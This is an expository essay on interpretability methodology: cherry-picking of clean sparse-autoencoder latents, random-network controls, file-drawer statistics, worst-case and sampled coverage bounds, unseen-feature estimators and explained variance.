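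The last stage of selection is publication. Papers tend to illustrate their findings with a few components, and researchers naturally choose good ones. If a paper includes only its best examples, readers can't tell how many worse ones the researchers looked at. Even critics of SAEs favor good examples. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 random latents from each SAE, but chose top scorers for a closer look, including one they labelled "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". They put the rest in supplementary materials, where readers can check them. Heap and colleagues went further and printed a random sample of latents from each version of their largest model.

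### What happens when part of the system is random

All this searching also makes it easier to find labels that fit by luck or for uninteresting reasons. A good check is to randomize part of the system, so that there is less to find, and see whether the method still produces labels that seem to fit.

The best-known control of this kind is a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They replaced all its weights with random numbers, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence.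 Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this better than chance.

The random BERT had learned nothing about films, but its activations, unlike the salmon's, contain real information about which words are in the sentence, because even a random network turns different words into different vectors. Some words are more common in positive reviews, and the probe could learn this from the labelled reviews it was trained on. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network computes sentiment.

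Méloux and colleagues then compared trained networks with 20 random versions of the same network. On a larger set of film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none were statistically distinguishable from probes on the random versions. This doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, because with only 20 random versions a layer had to beat all of them to pass, and the later layers did show an upward trend. Probes for parts of speech passed in BERT's middle layers, and probes for the locations of places passed in the last layers of another model, Pythia-160M. The control for Pythia-160M kept the trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them.

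Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to SAEs. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and gave each model random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In one version they kept the trained word vectors. They trained new SAEs on each model, labelled 100 random latents per SAE, and scored how well the labels predicted the latents' activity. In many settings, the scores for the random models were close to those for the trained models, especially at larger sizes. But the labels failed when each occurrence of a word got a fresh random vector. This suggests that the labels reflected regularities in the text, which remain after the text passes through a random network.

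The latents themselves did differ. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if those layers deal with more abstract properties. In the random models, they still mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word 'however'" can be accurate in both kinds of network, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a latent represents something abstract or only responds to a particular word.

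Some comparisons do favor trained networks. In one on Pythia-1B, *SAEBench* found that SAEs from the trained model generally scored significantly higher than SAEs from a random one. *SAEBench* cautions against reading too much into this, because most of its tests were designed to compare SAEs on the same model. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work in which label scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer, and work on chess in which SAEs found much more structure in a trained model. They suspect that language is unusual because its concepts are already rare and distinct in the text. So the controls show that a high label score is weak evidence of learned computation in language models, without establishing that trained and random networks are equally understandable.

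Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which stores each latent's direction. The table compares their three controls with the two that randomise the language model.

| Control | What is random | What is still trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random BERT | The whole language model | The probe | The probe predicts sentiment better than chance |
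| Random Pythia | The language model, with or without its word vectors | The SAE | Label scores often close to those for the trained model |
| Frozen decoder | Every latent's direction | The language model and the encoder | About 57% of variance reproduced, against 85% for a normal SAE |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The starting point of every direction | The language model, the encoder, and small changes to the directions | Mean label score of 0.88, against 0.90 |
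| Frozen encoder | The encoder's weights | The language model, the decoder, and the threshold for each latent | About 30% of latents have a label score above 0.7 |

The comparison that gets the most attention comes from the middle layer of Gemma-2 2B, where random directions scored 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's summary) and trained ones scored 0.90. Guessing would score 0.5. Saying that random directions do as well as trained ones would overstate this result.

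First, training could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) If $u$ is the starting direction, the new one can be $0.8u + 0.6w$, where $w$ is any direction at right angles to $u$. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given feature. Turning it this far can raise the similarity to about 0.6, which is far above chance but not a match.

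Second, the encoder was fully trained, and it determines when a latent is active, which is what a label describes. Changing the decoder was therefore unlikely to ruin the labels. Scores did drop in the frozen-encoder control, which randomises what the labels describe. The label test therefore seems to detect a random encoder but not a random decoder, so a good label is little evidence that the network uses the latent's direction.

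Other tests do depend on the directions, and the controls still do surprisingly well on them. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the constraint so that each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, which meant it could reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a given feature. They then swapped latents to change one fact about a city while leaving its other facts alone. The constrained SAE scored 0.68 on this test, and a normal one scored 0.72. In a test of how well a single latent identifies a concept, the scores were 0.64 and 0.72. When there are more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests and not as a verdict on SAEs, which seems right.

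### False labels and unrepresentative components

A researcher can be wrong about a clean component in two ways. The label may be false, as the one about songs is for neuron 221, or it may be true of a component that is unlike most others, as the best 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL are.

Suppose that researchers label the 500 clearest-looking latents of an SAE that has 10,000, and that 50 of the labels are false. They would claim to have covered 5% of the latents, when the true figure is 4.5%, which is a small error. Now suppose that someone notices that 90% of the labels were true and concludes that 90% of all the latents could be labelled correctly. That estimate could be wrong by almost any amount, because the researchers picked the 500 for being clear. Only this second mistake generalizes from the selected latents to the whole network, and it would remain even if all 500 labels were true.

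Labelling components wrongly and choosing unrepresentative ones are mistakes that need different remedies. Comparisons with random networks and tests on new text sources and fresh passages help to catch false labels, but they can't show whether the labelled components are typical. A random sample of components can show that, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues, for example, both sampled latents at random and still got high label scores from partly random systems.

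Components that are easy to describe can also be unrepresentative in how much they matter. Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), point out that readers shown a neuron with a clear meaning tend to assume it is typical of the network and responsible for a definite part of its behaviour. One famous example is a neuron in a text-predicting network that tracked whether a product review was positive. When other researchers later removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

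Morcos and Leavitt review work on image networks that measures class selectivity, which is how differently a neuron responds to different categories of image. A neuron that responds to cats and little else is highly selective and easy to label. Removing such neurons one at a time did no more harm than removing neurons with no obvious meaning. But removing a neuron from a finished network can't show whether it was necessary during training, since other neurons may do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. Networks with much less selectivity performed about as well, and sometimes better.

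Other results suggest that selective neurons matter more. One study that removed many neurons at once found selectivity mildly helpful, and another found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features harmed language models more than removing other neurons. There doesn't seem to be a general rule about whether clean components matter more or less than others.

### The case for studying clean examples first

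In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a short essay defending case studies, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that young sciences usually start with striking observations and get reliable measurements later. Before anyone could use white blood cell counts in cancer research, someone had to notice cells, as Robert Hooke did with a microscope. Interpretability seems to be at a similarly early stage, since researchers still disagree about whether "features" are the right thing to look for.

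They also argue that some observations remain convincing even when cherry-picked, because the pattern is too detailed to be noise or a fault in the instrument. They call this the "signal of structure". Hooke's drawing of cells would be just as convincing if he had looked at hundreds of dull things and never mentioned them. They think the same is true of the weights between curve-detecting neurons in the image network InceptionV1. This is a good argument, so selection alone is no reason to dismiss a well-documented case.

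The argument depends on where the structure comes from. Olah and Jermyn mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network. Some of these maps look highly structured, but most of that structure comes from the original image. Morcos and Leavitt describe tests in which many such methods gave nearly the same maps after all the network's parameters had been replaced with random ones. Similarly, much of the structure in the latents of random Pythia models comes from the text. Comparison with a random network is therefore a useful check on a striking observation, even for people who distrust statistics.

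Olah and Jermyn distrust metrics, or at least those that reduce a network to a single number. They describe an attempt to improve their own SAE-like method. The summary statistics looked promising, but they had to read individual features to discover that the change had misled them. The random controls strengthen this part of their case, because if an average label score can barely separate a normal SAE from one with constrained random directions, someone has to look at the latents themselves.

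One clean example is enough to show that some components have a simple description, or that a network can learn a particular mechanism. Each verified case also slightly raises the lower bound on how much of the network is understood. A broader claim needs evidence from components that nobody chose for being clean. Hooke published his drawing of cork cells in 1665, but biologists did not propose that all plants and animals consist of cells until the late 1830s, after many tissues had been examined. The equivalent for a network would be to state what a clean case implies about other components, then test this on a random sample of them.

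Clean cases can't support a claim about proportions, such as that most of a model is interpretable. They also can't show that something is absent, such as a representation of a plan to deceive users, because it could be in a component nobody has described. Both kinds of claim require evidence from the components that researchers passed over, including a count of how many there were.

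## Estimating what was examined and never reported

Psychologists have long suspected that published studies are a biased sample of the studies researchers carry out. In 1979, Robert Rosenthal described the extreme case in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, where journals contain only the 5% of studies that found a nonexistent effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers. Interpretability papers similarly leave out neurons, latents and circuits that researchers examined but failed to explain.

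### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

Rosenthal calculated how many hidden studies it would take to overturn a published finding. Each study has a score $Z$, the measured effect divided by its standard error. If there is no effect, $Z$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. To combine $k$ studies, one adds their scores and divides by $\sqrt{k}$, because the sum of $k$ independent scores has variance $k$.

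Now suppose that another $N$ studies are in file drawers and that their scores average zero. They add nothing to the sum, but the divisor grows to $\sqrt{k+N}$. The combined result is only just significant when

$$\frac{\sum Z_i}{\sqrt{k+N}} = 1.645, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{\left(\sum Z_i\right)^2}{2.706} - k.$$

This $N$ is the fail-safe number. For ten studies with $Z = 2$ each, the $Z$ values sum to 20, so $N$ is $400/2.706 - 10$, or about 138. Rosenthal suggested that publication bias is unlikely to be a problem if $N$ is more than $5k + 10$. That threshold is 60 here, so these ten studies would pass.

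Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, describe two standard objections, one of which is that the hidden studies may not average zero. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, points out that they can't average zero if researchers hide studies for failing to reach significance. When there is no effect and every score above 1.645 gets published, the remaining scores average −0.1085. Using this average instead of zero reduces the number of hidden studies needed in the example from 138 to 59, just below Rosenthal's threshold. If the hidden studies had found the opposite effect, with $Z = -2$, seven would be enough.

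Scargle also imagined 1,000 studies of an effect that does not exist, of which only the 50 significant ones are published, leaving 19 hidden studies for every published one. Rosenthal's formula implies that it would take 78 hidden studies per published one to overturn the result, so a reader who guessed the true number would still wrongly conclude that the effect was real. A corrected formula by Iyengar and Greenhouse lowers this to 11.4, so the same reader would rightly doubt the effect.

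The other objection is that the fail-safe number measures statistical significance, not effect size. A study with 100 times as many participants can reach the same $Z$ with an effect one tenth as large, so a trivial effect can have a large fail-safe number.

### The methods that came after

Selection models include a function for the probability that a study with a given score gets published. The analyst then estimates the true effect that best accounts for the published results. The function is hard to choose, and Scargle regarded it as unknowable.

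Duval and Tweedie's trim-and-fill method starts with a plot of each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely and evenly around the average, so a gap on one side suggests that some are missing. The method estimates how many and fills the gap with mirror images of studies on the other side. But the plot can be uneven even when no studies are missing. Uri Simonsohn objected on the blog Data Colada in 2017 that interpreting such plots this way requires assuming no relationship between a study's size and the effect it investigates. Researchers who expect a small effect may sensibly recruit more people.

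*P-Curve*, by Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, describes a method that uses only significant results and examines the distribution of their p-values, called the p-curve. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. Real effects produce more p-values near 0.01 than near 0.04, whereas both are equally common when there is no effect. A p-curve can therefore help rule out selective reporting as the only explanation for a set of findings, but it doesn't show how many studies went unreported.

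Researchers can also hide individual analyses rather than whole studies. If each study has a 5% chance of a false positive, it takes about 180 studies to get nine. Replication Index's *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026) notes that 18 studies could be enough if researchers try several analyses and report only the ones that work.

### Why these methods don't estimate coverage

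These methods were designed for average effects, but coverage is a proportion. One well-verified component is enough to show that coverage is above zero, so the nearest equivalent of a fail-safe number would be the number of messy components needed to push coverage below some level. For example, 30 clean components are less than 10% of the total if there are more than 270 messy ones. In a network with 1,000 components, we would still need to know how many of the other 970 are messy.

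Most labels also come without a standard error or a p-value, so there is nothing to plot. Selection models are the closest to useful, because one can use the odds formula from the previous section to work backwards from the published odds. If 30 of 40 published components are clean, the odds are 3 to 1. If clean components were ten times as likely to be published as messy ones, the original odds were 0.3 to 1, so 23% of all components are clean. If they were 30 times as likely, 9% are clean.

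To choose between 10 and 30, we need to know roughly how many components researchers tried, which papers rarely report. *Position* (2026), a paper about disclosure in interpretability, audited ten papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims. No similar audit seems to exist for the number of components researchers examined.

### Worst-case bounds

One can still say something about hand-picked components without guessing how the researcher picked them. Suppose a researcher picks 40 components from a network of 1,000 and finds that 30 are clean. If none of the other 960 are clean, the true share is 3%. If all of them are, it is 99%. With $c$ clean components among $n$ examined, out of $N$ in total,

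$$\frac{c}{N} \;\le\; \text{coverage} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{n-c}{N}.$$

The gap between the bounds is the share of components that nobody examined, here 96%. Narrowing it to ten percentage points would mean examining 900 components. The upper bound is below 100% only because of the ten failures, so a paper that leaves out its failures provides no upper bound.

The bounds can be much tighter if components are weighted by importance. Suppose the researcher measures every component's effect on the output, and that these effects add up. If the 30 clean components account for 35% of the total effect and the ten failures for 15%, then between 35% and 85% of the effect is covered. This could often be practical, since a computer can measure the effect of removing a component without anyone having to explain it.

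### Random samples

Picking components at random narrows the estimate far more than picking a few extra ones by hand. If a researcher draws 100 components at random and finds 20 clean ones, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is roughly 13 to 29%, a width of 16 points compared with 96 for the hand-picked 40. If none of the 100 were clean, the true share would probably be below 3%, because a share of 3% would produce at least one clean component about 95% of the time.

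Researchers already draw random samples of SAE latents, but mostly to compare designs. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) asked people whether each of 150 randomly sampled latents from the language model Pythia-2.8B was interpretable (yes, no or maybe), without telling them which SAE it came from. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) ran a similar blinded study of 81 SAEs and found that people rated three designs about equally. Researchers could also have used either sample to estimate coverage, counting "maybe" answers as failures for a low estimate and as successes for a high one.

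The definition of "clean" can matter more than the size of the sample. In an intruder test, someone sees several passages that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* gave this test to people for 56 latents. They were right 65% of the time on average, scoring above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Coverage of these latents is therefore about 33% if "clean" means a score above 80%, and about 86% if it means at least 30%. If the 56 were a random sample, the interval around the 33% would run from 23% to 47%, far below 86%.

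It also matters which components could have entered the sample. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an SAE trained on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. The researchers sampled 150 latents, 50 from each of three frequency bands, and 141 remained after they screened out those with unsuitable activity patterns. Of these, 61 did better than chance on an intruder test at the 5% level, a weaker standard than the one used for the paper's main results. That is 43% of the 141, or 41% if the nine excluded latents count as failures.

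But the bands covered only latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. The study did not sample the other 60% of latents, so worst-case bounds still apply to them. If 41% of the latents in the sampled range are clean, coverage of the whole SAE is between 16% and 76%, before allowing for sampling error. The lower end seems more likely, because an earlier comparison in the same study found almost no clearly interpretable latents in a high-frequency band.

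Finally, the test can give wrong results. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes one latent, from an SAE for the language model Apertus-8B, that received five different labels when the labelling procedure was run on five samples of text. In one test, a model used each label to predict how active the latent would be, and the scores ranged from −0.47 to 0.53. The label with the best score, "Specific names or titles followed by a brief description", got only 0.50 on a second test, about what guessing would give. The label with the worst score tied for the best result on the second test. Whether this latent counts as clean therefore depends partly on which sample happened to be used for labelling and partly on which test a researcher prefers.

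One can correct for these mistakes if their rates are known. Let $q$ be the share of sampled components that pass, $s$ the chance that a clean component passes, and $f$ the chance that a messy one does. Then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

If $q$ is 20%, $s$ is 90% and $f$ is 10%, the true share is 12.5%, and about 44% of the passes are false. A larger sample would measure $q$ more precisely but would not lower the proportion of false passes, so it may be better to spend some of the effort on testing components a second time. The random controls in the previous section could also help estimate $f$.

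### Sampling promising components more heavily

A random sample contains many components that a researcher has no wish to study. One can favour promising components and still estimate coverage without bias, provided every component has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If component $i$ has a chance $\pi_i$, it stands for $1/\pi_i$ components, and

$$\text{estimated coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{clean and examined}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

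Suppose that a quick automatic score marks 100 of 1,000 components as promising. A researcher draws 50 of these at random and another 50 from the remaining 900, and finds 40 clean components in the first group and five in the second. The raw figure of 45% is badly biased because each promising component had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, while each of the others had a 1 in 18 chance. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by multiplying the first count by 2 and the second by 18. The estimated number of clean components is then $40 \times 2 + 5 \times 18 = 170$, or 17% of the total.

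The 95% interval is roughly 10 to 24%. A simple random sample of 100 would have been about as precise, but would have produced about 17 clean components to study instead of 45. The estimate is weak because 90 of the estimated 170 are extrapolated from just five components.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses this kind of weighting to check an AI judge that sorts models' descriptions of their own behaviour into categories. The researchers deliberately gave raters extra examples from the rare categories, then weighted the results so that those categories would not have too much influence on the average.

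The same approach makes it easy to switch between coverage by use and coverage by count. Suppose someone picks a random token and then a random latent active on it, in an SAE where the same number of latents are active on every token. A latent that is active ten times as often is ten times as likely to be picked, so the unweighted result measures coverage by use. Weighting each latent by the inverse of its frequency gives coverage by count.

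Weighting can't correct a sample that a researcher picked by intuition. Nobody knows each component's chance of being picked, and many had no chance because they never appeared on the researcher's screen. In that case, only worst-case bounds require no guesswork.

### Features that nobody has found

All of these estimates assume a complete list of components, but no such list exists for a network's features. Estimating how many features are undiscovered is more like what ecologists do when they estimate how many species live in a forest after seeing only some of them.

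The standard methods use the number of species that turned up exactly once, $f_1$, and exactly twice, $f_2$. If many species turned up only once, there are probably others that the ecologist narrowly missed. In 1953 I. J. Good published an estimate that he had developed with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where they were breaking codes, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. After $n$ observations, the chance that the next one belongs to an unseen species is about $f_1/n$. The Chao1 estimator instead gives the total number of species:

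$$\text{estimated total} = \text{number observed} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

*Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (2020) attributes it to a 1984 paper by Anne Chao.

To see where the second formula comes from, let $\lambda_i$ be the number of times species $i$ should turn up on average. If sightings are independent, the expected numbers of species that turn up zero, one and two times are

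$$f_0 = \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad f_1 = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives $f_1^2 \le 2 f_0 f_2$, so the number of unseen species is at least $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound in expectation, exact only if all species are equally common.

Suppose researchers record 1,000 appearances of features and find 300 different features, of which 100 appear once and 50 appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate is $100/1{,}000$, so about 10% of further appearances would be of new features. Chao1 estimates the total number of features as $300 + 100^2/100 = 400$. The researchers would have found about 75% of the features, but these would account for about 90% of appearances. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) calls the 90% figure "sample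 coverage", which weights each feature by how often it occurs.

The Good–Turing estimate is much more reliable than Chao1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 10,000 independent observations, the estimate is within about five percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time, however common or rare the species are. Chao1 has no similar guarantee when there are many very rare features. For example, a network might have 300 common features, each expected to appear three times in a sample, and 3,000 rare ones, each expected to appear 0.01 times. On average, Good–Turing correctly estimates an 8% chance that the next observation is a new feature. Chao1 estimates a total of about 356 features, when there are really 3,300.

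Each activation contains many features at once, whereas an observation in a forest records a single species. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to such observations. The formula is still $f_1/n$, but it now estimates the number of new features in the next observation. If 500 features appeared exactly once in 10,000 tokens, the next token should contain 0.05 new features on average.

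A harder requirement is that researchers recognise a feature when they see it again. This is difficult with SAEs because of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE may replace one latent with several narrower ones. For example, a latent for punctuation might become separate latents for commas and full stops. Suppose 40 of the 50 features that appeared twice in the earlier example each split into two features that appear once.

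| | Before splitting | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Features found | 300 | 340 |
| Appeared once | 100 | 180 |
| Appeared twice | 50 | 10 |
| Chance that the next is new (Good–Turing) | 10% | 18% |
| Estimated total (Chao1) | 400 | 1,960 |

The network and the text are unchanged, but the estimated total is almost five times as large.

No published study seems to apply either estimator to neurons, latents or circuits. The nearest examples estimate what a language model could produce. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of Good–Turing to estimate how many mathematical theorems models know but haven't yet listed. Including these theorems changes how the models rank. Theorems are easier to count than features because mathematicians mostly agree on when two statements are the same theorem. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies both estimators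 to models' outputs. Its procedure counts paraphrases as different outputs, a problem much like feature splitting. This inflates $f_1$, so the paper treats its estimates of novelty as upper bounds.

Suitable data exist for latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction, much as an ecologist might record which species turned up on each of 96 visits. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of them, and a tenth in no more than 5%.

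Gerasimov and colleagues did not estimate a total from this record, and such an estimate would be hard to trust. They counted two latents as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and a stricter threshold would make more latents look new. The 96 SAEs are also less independent than 96 visits to a forest, because they share a training method and may all miss the same rare features.

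A list that comes from outside the network avoids some of these problems. Someone could write down 200 concepts in advance and check how many have a matching latent, which gives a proportion with an ordinary confidence interval. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) similarly surveyed how fully their SAEs for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet covered particular topics, and found that rarer concepts tended to need larger SAEs. A proportion estimated from a list would apply only to that list, though, and no list of human concepts will include features that people have no word for.

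### What a paper would need to report

Researchers should report at least how many components they tried, how many failed, and what full set these came from. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, and roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. If half of the remaining latents were clean, coverage would be 50% of the active latents but 17.5% of all latents.

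Readers also need to know how the researchers decided when to stop looking. Suppose that 10% of components are clean, and a researcher draws components at random, stops at the first clean one, and reports one success out of the number drawn. The reported share will average 26%, because an early success ends the search. A researcher who decides in advance to stop after $r$ successes, with $r$ at least 2, can remove the bias by reporting $(r-1)/(n-1)$ instead of $r/n$, where $n$ is the number of components drawn.

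The number of analyses also matters, because a paper that reports one variant would look the same whether the researchers had tried one or 20. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran 1,320 defensible variants of a circuit analysis and reports that the conclusions flipped at a rate of 73%. The choice of metric had the largest influence, but holding it constant lowered the rate by only 14 percentage points.

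Readers can't reliably detect this kind of selection afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations of how an input would have to change for a model to give a different output. Even when the procedure is public and reproducible, cherry-picked explanations can be indistinguishable from ordinary ones, because the result doesn't show which alternatives the researcher discarded. The paper concludes that rules for choosing and reporting explanations must be in place beforehand.

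In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) investigated whether a language model reuses the computation behind an answer when it later explains that answer. He fixed the methods, controls and decision rules before looking at the test data, analysed each test set once, and reported methods he had abandoned during development. He argues that if someone keeps replacing methods until one succeeds, the success is not evidence.

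Researchers can make such commitments public by preregistering a study, publishing the plan before they have results. *Rigor in AI* (2025) notes that negative results are less likely to appear in AI research, and recommends preregistration as a way to limit selective reporting. But a preregistered study can still go unpublished. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) discusses a remedy called registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before there are any results. Its own approach includes a public catalogue to which researchers can only add entries, so a failed test stays visible.

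Exploratory work is harder to plan, but researchers can still keep a log of what they open and put a random sample beside the examples they choose. Templeton and colleagues warned that they had chosen their four opening examples, including a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for being straightforward, and that these did not represent the rest. Later they scored random samples of 100 latents and 100 neurons, and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average.

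*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) argues that papers should publish their thresholds, datasets and code in a structured form that lets an auditor recompute the statistics. A record of how researchers selected their examples would fit easily into the same form. For an SAE with 16,000 latents, they might report that 20 of 100 randomly drawn latents passed a particular test. They might also report that they separately examined 60 promising latents, stopped as planned after finding ten that passed, and printed four. Readers could use the random sample to estimate coverage and the record of the separate search to see how hard the researchers had to look for their examples.

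## Explained variance and what it leaves out

Explained variance, unlike a count of explained features, doesn't require a complete list of features. Researchers run ordinary text through the network, rebuild every activation with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and measure how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The result includes activations that nobody has looked at, so it avoids the bias that comes from choosing what to describe. But an SAE can reproduce an activation that nobody understands, even without finding the features it is made of.

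### How the measure works

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's average squared error divided by the total variance of the activations:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Explained variance is $1 - \text{FVU}$. It is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and zero for an SAE that outputs the average activation every time.

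Suppose activations have two coordinates. One is always 3 or −3, the other is always 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The total variance is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. An SAE that reproduces the larger coordinate exactly and always outputs zero for the smaller one has an average squared error of 1, so its FVU is 10%. It explains 90% of the variance but loses one of the two things the activation encodes. If the smaller coordinate were also 3 or −3, the same SAE would have an FVU of 50%. FVU therefore weights information by how far it moves the activation, which may differ from how much the network relies on it.

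The choice of tokens can also change the explained variance. In GPT-2 small, the activation at the first token of a passage is usually more than ten times as long as those at later tokens. If it were exactly ten times as long, first tokens would account for about 61% of the variance in passages of 64 tokens, and an SAE could score well by reproducing first-token activations and little else. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by rescaling every activation to the same length.

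In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that each of their three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance at a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Some newer figures are higher. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained, with about 160 latents active per token, explain 85% at the middle layer of Gemma-2 2B, 89% at a later layer, and 80.5% at the middle layer of Llama-3 8B.

This is not clear evidence of progress, because these models are probably much smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model needs a larger SAE to reach the same error. Explained variance also rises when more latents can be active at once, so the figure means little without the number of active latents.

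### The predictable part of the error

Researchers sometimes call the reconstruction error dark matter. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that much of it has a simple structure. They studied existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations from each model. They left out the first 200 tokens of every passage, which are easier to reconstruct. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 of the activations to predict the error from the original activation, and tested it on the rest.

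In the two-coordinate example, a linear map can predict some SAE errors but not others. If the SAE always outputs zero for the smaller coordinate, the error is that coordinate, and a linear map predicts it perfectly. Suppose instead that the SAE outputs a value 0.5 too high when the two coordinates have the same sign and 0.5 too low when they don't. The error then depends on whether the signs match, and no linear map can predict it better than by guessing zero.

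In real SAEs, the linear map predicted the error with an $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72, where 1 is a perfect prediction. It did worse for SAEs with more latents and for those with more latents active at once. Engels and colleagues' summary is that about half of the error is linearly predictable.

Shi and colleagues point out that this $R^2$ is an average over coordinates, so it can differ from the share of the total error that the map predicts. Suppose the error has a variance of 9 in one coordinate and 1 in another, and the map predicts 10% of the variance in the first and 90% in the second. The average $R^2$ is 0.5, but the map predicts only $(0.9 + 0.9)/10 = 18\%$ of the total variance.

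The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of the activation predicted the squared length of the error with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, did much worse except in the first few layers.

We would expect this if the error consists largely of ordinary features that the SAE has no latent for. Suppose that feature $i$ has unit direction $y_i$ and adds $s_i y_i$ to the activation whenever it is present, and that all the directions are at right angles. If $M$ is the set of features the SAE lacks, the squared length of the error is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features in $M$ that are present. The dot product of the activation with the vector $a = \sum_{i \in M} s_i y_i$ equals this sum exactly. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is imperfect.

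### Errors that the SAE itself introduces

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources. If an SAE has learned the first $m$ features, its error is

$$h - \hat{h} = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i y_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(h)}_{\text{not sparse}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{mistakes on learned features}}.$$

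Here $w_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in this activation, and a hat marks the SAE's version of a quantity. The dense term stands for anything a few directions can't capture, such as noise. A linear map should be able to predict most of the missing features and perhaps much of the dense term. It should predict the SAE's mistakes poorly, because the SAE is a nonlinear function of its input.

They tested this by treating an SAE's own output as the activation, so that they knew exactly which features it contained. They removed some latents to imitate missing features, and added noise to imitate the dense term and the mistakes. Their estimates tracked the amount of noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 for the dense term and 0.90 for the mistakes. But the method failed when they repeated the test with sums of random vectors, so it depends on properties of real latents that nobody has fully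 identified.

Other tests suggest that nonlinear error, the part of an SAE's error that a linear map can't predict, differs from the linear part. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part of one Gemma 2 9B SAE's error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. Its latents also scored about five percentage points lower on a label test. These differences are modest and come from a single starting SAE.

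They also tried a slower and better method of choosing which latents to activate, without changing the latents' directions. This lowered the total fraction of variance unexplained by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Using SAEs from earlier parts of the network worked better, predicting up to about 10% of the total error.

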